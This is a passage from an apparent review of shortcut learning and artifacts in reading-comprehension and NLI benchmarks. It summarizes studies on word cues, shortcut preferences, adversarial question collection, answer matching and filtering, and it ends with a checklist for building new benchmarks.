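In SNLI, the test picked out many more words than earlier studies had, including common words only slightly associated with a label, such as "for" and "to". Models learn these associations. When Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model trained on SNLI, it assigned a label 8 to 15 points more probability for the words most associated with that label than for the words least associated with it. Single words are very unnatural inputs, though, and the effect may be smaller in whole sentences.

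The standard is probably too strict for language in general. Gardner and colleagues themselves mention a grammar task in which "of" after "have" almost always attaches to the noun, and they don't count this as an artifact. The standard is easier to defend for a reading test, where the answer is supposed to come from the passage.

A more serious limitation is that the z-test examines one word at a time, while word matching depends on whether a word in the question also occurs in the passage. Every word in a benchmark could therefore pass the test even if word matching solved every question. To detect this, the designer would have to test word overlap as a separate feature.

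### What models learn first

A training set usually contains some questions that a shortcut can solve and some that it can't. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when the proportions change. They made a hard and an easy version of several thousand SQuAD items. For the question "When did Luther graduate?", the hard version's passage says that he entered university in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506, so a system has to connect "graduate" with "received his master's degree". The easy version leaves out the sentence with 1501, so 1506 is the only date in the passage.

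They built a second set around word matching, in which the hard passage only paraphrased the question, while the easy one also contained a sentence that repeated most of the question's words.

They then trained BERT and BiDAF, an older and simpler network, on different mixtures. BiDAF's F1 on hard questions from the Luther set was 69% after training on hard questions alone, but 55% when 90% of the training questions were easy. The scores on easy questions changed much less, so a model trained only on hard questions could still answer easy ones.

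The easy questions were also quicker to learn. BERT reached an F1 of 90% on its training questions after 250 steps with the easy version and 350 with the hard one. With most of its final layer switched off, it needed 96 working units to reach 91% on the easy questions and 384 to reach the same score on the hard ones.

Lai and colleagues suggest that training adjusts a model in whichever direction reduces its errors fastest, which early on means learning the shortcut. If 90% of the questions are easy, few errors remain once the model has learned the shortcut, so there is little pressure to learn anything else. If only 10% are easy, most of the errors remain and the model goes on learning. This fits their results, although even with 10% easy questions, BiDAF's gap between easy and harder questions only narrowed from 27 points to 24.

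The two versions are not perfectly matched. Deleting the rival dates also shortens the passage, which may itself speed up learning. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 6 of the 36 answerable hard questions didn't need the paraphrase.

### Which shortcuts models prefer

When several shortcuts work, models don't learn them equally. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained BERT and RoBERTa on span questions that three different shortcuts could all solve:

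- looking in the first sentence of the passage
- looking in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question
- picking the only name or date of the right type

They then tested the models on questions where only one of the three worked. The models did best when the answer was in the first sentence, so they had relied mainly on position.

For multiple-choice questions, Shinoda and colleagues compared two shortcuts: choosing the option that shares the most words with the passage and question, and choosing an option that contains a word associated with right answers. In RACE, the word most strongly associated with right answers was "and". The models relied more on overlap at first but ended up relying more on the associated word. The researchers suggest that a model needs more examples to learn a quirk of one dataset than to learn to use overlap.

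A designer can add training questions that a shortcut gets wrong, but the proportion needed depends on the shortcut. BERT did equally well on questions the shortcut could and couldn't solve when the position shortcut failed on 70% of its training questions, the telltale-word shortcut on 80%, or the overlap shortcut in multiple choice on 90%. For the word-matching and answer-type shortcuts in SQuAD, BERT did better at almost every proportion on the questions the shortcut could solve.

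Shinoda and colleagues conclude that changing the mixture is not enough to stop word matching. But questions whose answer lies outside the sentence most similar to the question tend to be harder for any reader, so BERT might do worse on them even if it had stopped matching words. Paired questions like those of Lai and colleagues would separate these explanations better.

### From one dataset to another

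If a system has learned the habits of one group of writers, it should do worse on questions from another group. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained BERT on each of five datasets and tested it on all five. The datasets were SQuAD 2.0, NewsQA, TriviaQA (questions by trivia enthusiasts, with documents found afterwards), Natural Questions, and QuAC (in which one person questions another about a Wikipedia article).

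| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0, F1 (%) | TriviaQA, F1 (%) | Natural Questions, F1 (%) | QuAC, F1 (%) | NewsQA, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

On every dataset, the model trained on that dataset did best by a wide margin. Models not trained on SQuAD scored up to 53.5% on it, and Sen and Saffari infer from this that SQuAD is one of the easier tests. That inference is weak, because a system that always abstains gets about 50% on SQuAD 2.0.

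The drops don't prove that the models had learned shortcuts, because the datasets also differ in topic, passage length and what counts as an answer. Comparing questions within a dataset gives better evidence. The more words an answerable question shared with its passage, the more of the five models got it right. For unanswerable questions, fewer models were right as the overlap increased, because high overlap led them to answer. The models' reliance on word matching apparently carried over from one dataset to the next.

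Patterns in a dataset can also make a model appear to understand negation. Sen and Saffari put a negation into every question, as in "Who didn't invent the telescope?", and counted abstaining as correct. The model trained on SQuAD abstained 97.9% of the time and the one trained on NewsQA 24.3%. But in SQuAD's training set, 85% of the questions with "n't" and 89% of those with "never" were unanswerable, so the SQuAD model could have done this well by treating either one as a signal to abstain.

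### Whether the writer sees the passage

Rogers and colleagues distinguish between questions from people who want to know something and questions from people who already know the answer and are testing someone. SQuAD's questions are the second kind, written by people who had the passage in front of them. Natural Questions consists of Google searches, and crowd workers later looked up the answers in Wikipedia. The people searching had not seen the passage, so they could not copy its wording.

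Real searches have drawbacks as test questions. Rogers and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly half of the questions in Natural Questions are ambiguous. Searches also tend to need less reasoning, because people don't expect a search engine to handle complicated questions. And a writer who can't see the passage may ask something it doesn't answer, as often happened in the pilots for MCScript.

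Hiding the passage from question writers doesn't ensure that a system must read the question. When Sen and Saffari cut every question down to its first word, the model trained on Natural Questions still had an F1 of 50.3%, which was 68% of its normal score. The model trained on SQuAD kept only 30% of its score. The comparison is unfair to Natural Questions because Sen and Saffari gave the model only the paragraph that a worker had marked as containing the answer. A paragraph of about 96 words may contain very few possible answers to a "who" question.

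So the two problems need separate remedies. Hiding the passage from the question writer reduces copied wording. The designer also has to choose passages with several possible answers of the right type, so that a model needs the question to pick the right one.

### Spans, options and free answers

Unlike span questions, multiple-choice questions can cover what a text only implies, but their options may reveal the answer. Chandak and colleagues found an extreme case in MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images in which each question has ten options. A model they trained on the options chose the correct answer 51% of the time without being given the image or the question.

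Free-form answers avoid both problems but have been hard to grade. Chandak and colleagues propose an alternative called *answer matching*, in which the model being tested is given only the question and writes its own answer. A second model is then given the question, that answer and the answer key, and checks whether the answer means the same thing as the key.

They first tried this on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a rule-based program can check. The table shows each method's agreement with that program, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

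| Grading method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately as right or wrong | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 grades the free answer without the key | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matches the free answer to the key | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 matches the free answer to the key | 0.98 |

In 85% of multiple-choice errors, a model picked the right option but could not produce the answer by itself.

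People graded 800 answers by hand for each of MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Recent models agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. The graders also compared answers with the key, so this shows that a model can do the comparison as well as a person, but not that the key is right.

In the new format, some small commercial chat models, including GPT-4o mini, moved up the rankings, while several open models fell. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20 points, and the best model got about 60%. Hardt, who co-wrote the paper, has argued that rankings survive flaws that make absolute scores misleading, but here the rankings changed even though the questions stayed the same.

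The method has limits. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions, because many made no sense without the options or had several right answers, and the remaining questions leaned towards science and mathematics. They also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving vague answers or several answers at once. For a reading test, the main limit is that even without options, a system can often be right by copying the sentence whose words best match the question.

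### Who writes the wrong options

Test-makers increasingly use language models to write the wrong options, which tends to add clues to the right answer, as it did in MMLU-Pro. Chandak and colleagues also examined a replication of MMLU in which a model wrote the questions and all the options. A model trained on those options alone got 61% right, compared with 39% on the original MMLU.

Model-written options that are meant to be wrong can also turn out to be correct. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of MMLU-Pro questions with such an option rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how an element's atomic number changes. The answer key is "zero", but one of the added options, "does not change", is also correct. Models score lower on questions like this, but the drop doesn't measure what they know.

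Rogers and colleagues describe STARC, a scheme for reading tests in which each wrong option is wrong in a different way. One misreads the sentence that contains the answer, another comes from a different part of the passage, and the last is plausible but has no support in the text. A system can't succeed only by preferring options that resemble the passage. Rogers and colleagues caution that nobody has yet shown that test-makers can write large numbers of such options without adding new clues.

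### Discarding or editing flawed items

After writing the questions, a designer can remove the ones that are too easy to guess. AFLite, the program used to filter *WinoGrande* (2019), does this automatically. The researchers first train a version of the language model RoBERTa on 6,000 of the sentences, then discard those sentences. RoBERTa turns each remaining sentence into a list of numbers, and AFLite removes the sentences that simple classifiers can solve from those numbers. The designer doesn't have to know which clues give the answers away. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that AFLite also removes examples with biases that nobody had identified before.

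Filtering can also harm a dataset. Nearly every SNLI item with the word "nobody" is a contradiction, so Gardner and colleagues warn that a filter might remove the word almost entirely. In WinoGrande, the filter broke up more than half of the paired questions, even though pairing had made the original schemas hard to solve with shortcuts.

Whether a filter works also depends on what it is meant to stop. GoldenSwag is a filtered subset of HellaSwag, and models that see only the answer options, without training on them, do worse on it than on HellaSwag. But after training on the options, Chandak and colleagues' model got 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

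A designer can edit a question instead of discarding it. Suppose that 60% of the questions with "ever" have the answer yes. If editors rewrite every one to reverse its answer but keep "ever", 60% will have the answer no, and the word will be as good a clue as before. If they rewrite only a random half this way, the split will become 50–50.

Gardner and colleagues checked this on two sets of edited items. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, edits reversed the answer 43% of the time for the typical word, and hardly any words still leaned toward one answer. In a set of film reviews, the editors had reversed every label, and the leans were no weaker than before. Contrast sets also usually reverse the answer, but this isn't a problem if researchers score them together with the original items, because the leans then cancel out.

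### Asking writers to fool a model

A designer can also show writers a model's answers while they work. In *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers wrote questions on SQuAD passages and highlighted the answers. A model answered each question immediately, and if its answer overlapped with the worker's by more than 40% F1, the worker had to try again. Bartolo and colleagues collected 12,000 questions against each of three models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa.

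In questions written to fool RoBERTa, the longest run of words shared with the passage averaged 2.0 words, compared with 3.0 in SQuAD. More of these questions also required paraphrase, comparison or background knowledge to answer.

They were also harder for people. Three other people tried each question in the validation and test sets, and none of the three gave the expected answer to 12% of the questions written against BiDAF and 17% of those written against RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues discarded these questions, though some may have been valid.

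Some questions exploited quirks of one particular model. The BERT model that the workers wrote questions against got no exact matches on the final questions, because the rules excluded any that it answered correctly. A BERT model retrained on the same data with a different random start got 19% exactly right.

The model that questions are written against can also affect how models rank. After training on SQuAD and all three new sets, RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on the questions written against BERT (65.1% to 62.2% F1) but lower on those written against RoBERTa (52.7% to 54.2%).

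Training on questions written to fool a model had mixed results. RoBERTa scored 22.1% on the questions written to fool it after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions, and 39.9% after training on 10,000 questions written to fool BiDAF, a much weaker model. Its F1 on SQuAD was only slightly lower after training on the BiDAF questions than on SQuAD questions (80.0% versus 82.8%), but it fell to 72.1% after training on the questions written to fool RoBERTa.

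For ANLI, writers tried to fool a model over three rounds, with a new model trained between rounds. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports that training on data from more rounds improved performance on questions of the same kind. Adding the older, ordinary data also improved scores on the older tests.

Kaushik and colleagues tested whether such training helps more generally. Earlier studies had compared datasets that differed in many ways, so Kaushik's team randomly assigned workers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool ELECTRA (a similar model), or ordinary questions with no model present. All three groups saw the same passages and got the same basic pay, with a bonus for each question that fooled the model.

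Training on the questions that had fooled BERT helped on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa scored 6 to 9 points higher on exact match on Bartolo and colleagues' three test sets than after training on ordinary questions. But on 12 other question answering datasets, models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse.

The experiment also suggests why. The table shows exact matches on questions from Natural Questions, after training on equal numbers of questions of each kind.

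| Training questions | BERT (%) | RoBERTa (%) | ELECTRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without a model | 48.6 | 51.0 | 55.7 |
| Written to fool BERT, successful or not | 46.4 | 50.6 | 52.6 |
| Written to fool BERT, successes only | 34.5 | 41.4 | 41.0 |

Asking workers to write questions that fool a model lowered scores by at most about three points. Keeping only the questions that did fool it lowered them by another 9 to 12. Those questions probably include too many odd ones and too few ordinary ones. When Kaushik and colleagues added the 23,100 Natural Questions examples they had started with, all the scores were between 72% and 74%.

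These results concern training, so they don't show that adversarial questions make a bad test. However, a test made up only of questions that one model got wrong is a poor measure of how systems handle ordinary questions.

### Models that haven't trained on the benchmark

Most evaluators now give a language model the test questions without training it on the benchmark first. Such a model hasn't learned from RACE to favour options that contain "and", or from SQuAD where the answers usually appear, so findings about quirks of a single training set matter much less for it. For instance, Chandak and colleagues' small model did much worse at answering MMLU-Pro from the options alone when they hadn't trained it on those options.

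An exception is a model whose developer trained it on the benchmark's training set. Outsiders usually can't check this for commercial models.

Models can use some clues without training on the benchmark. They can pick the odd one out, associate "not" with contradiction, or answer a "when" question with the only date in the passage. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that language models held up better on damaged items in MNLI's style than on cue-free ones, even though all the items were new. For models not trained on the benchmark, the z-test can therefore flag quirks they couldn't have learned and miss clues that don't depend on a particular word.

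It is less clear whether Lai and colleagues' account of learning applies. Developers train language models on enormous mixtures of text and tasks, and the same thing might happen in any part of the mixture where easy questions dominate. Lai and colleagues' largest model was a small version of BERT, so their results don't show whether it does.

Adversarially written tests can still be unfair. If test-makers keep only the questions that one company's model failed, that model will look worse than it should compared with its rivals. Answer matching needs no adjustment because Chandak and colleagues developed it for language models that answer in their own words.

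### A checklist for a new benchmark

1. List what a reader should know after reading the passage, before anyone writes a question. Dunietz and colleagues' questions from such a list exposed gaps that XLNet's score on RACE had hidden.
2. Run a pilot to decide whether the writers should see the passage. Seeing it encourages copied wording, and hiding it produces questions that the passage doesn't answer, as MCScript's pilots showed.
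3. Use many writers and vary what they see. Gardner and colleagues point out that more writers will cancel out individual habits but not those that come from shared instructions. They suggest prompting writers with pictures or randomly chosen words.
4. Ask for free answers wherever a question has a single right answer, and grade them by matching. If options are unavoidable, train a model on the options alone and see how it does. The 51% on MMMU-Pro came from a test of this kind.
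5. Look for clues in the finished questions. In span tests, begin with the position of the answer, and in multiple choice with telltale words, since Shinoda and colleagues' models took to these most readily. Then measure word overlap, which a test of single words will miss.
6. Give strong current models the questions without the passage. On BioASQ, a classifier found no useful clues in the wording, yet GPT-4o kept 89% of its above-chance performance without any evidence to read.
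7. If models help to select the questions, use several models and keep some of the questions that they solved. Retraining BERT was enough to solve 19% of the questions that had beaten it, and Kaushik and colleagues' models did much worse after training only on questions that had fooled BERT.
8. Have people who didn't write the questions answer them. In Bartolo and colleagues' hardest set, 17% of the questions failed this check.
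9. Publish edited versions of some items, with the answer reversed in about half of them. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, name the lack of public challenge sets as one of the field's main problems.
10. Repeat the checks after every repair, because Balepur and colleagues found that repairs often add new flaws, and again when stronger models appear. RoBERTa reached an F1 of 74.1% on the questions written to defeat BiDAF, only four points below people.
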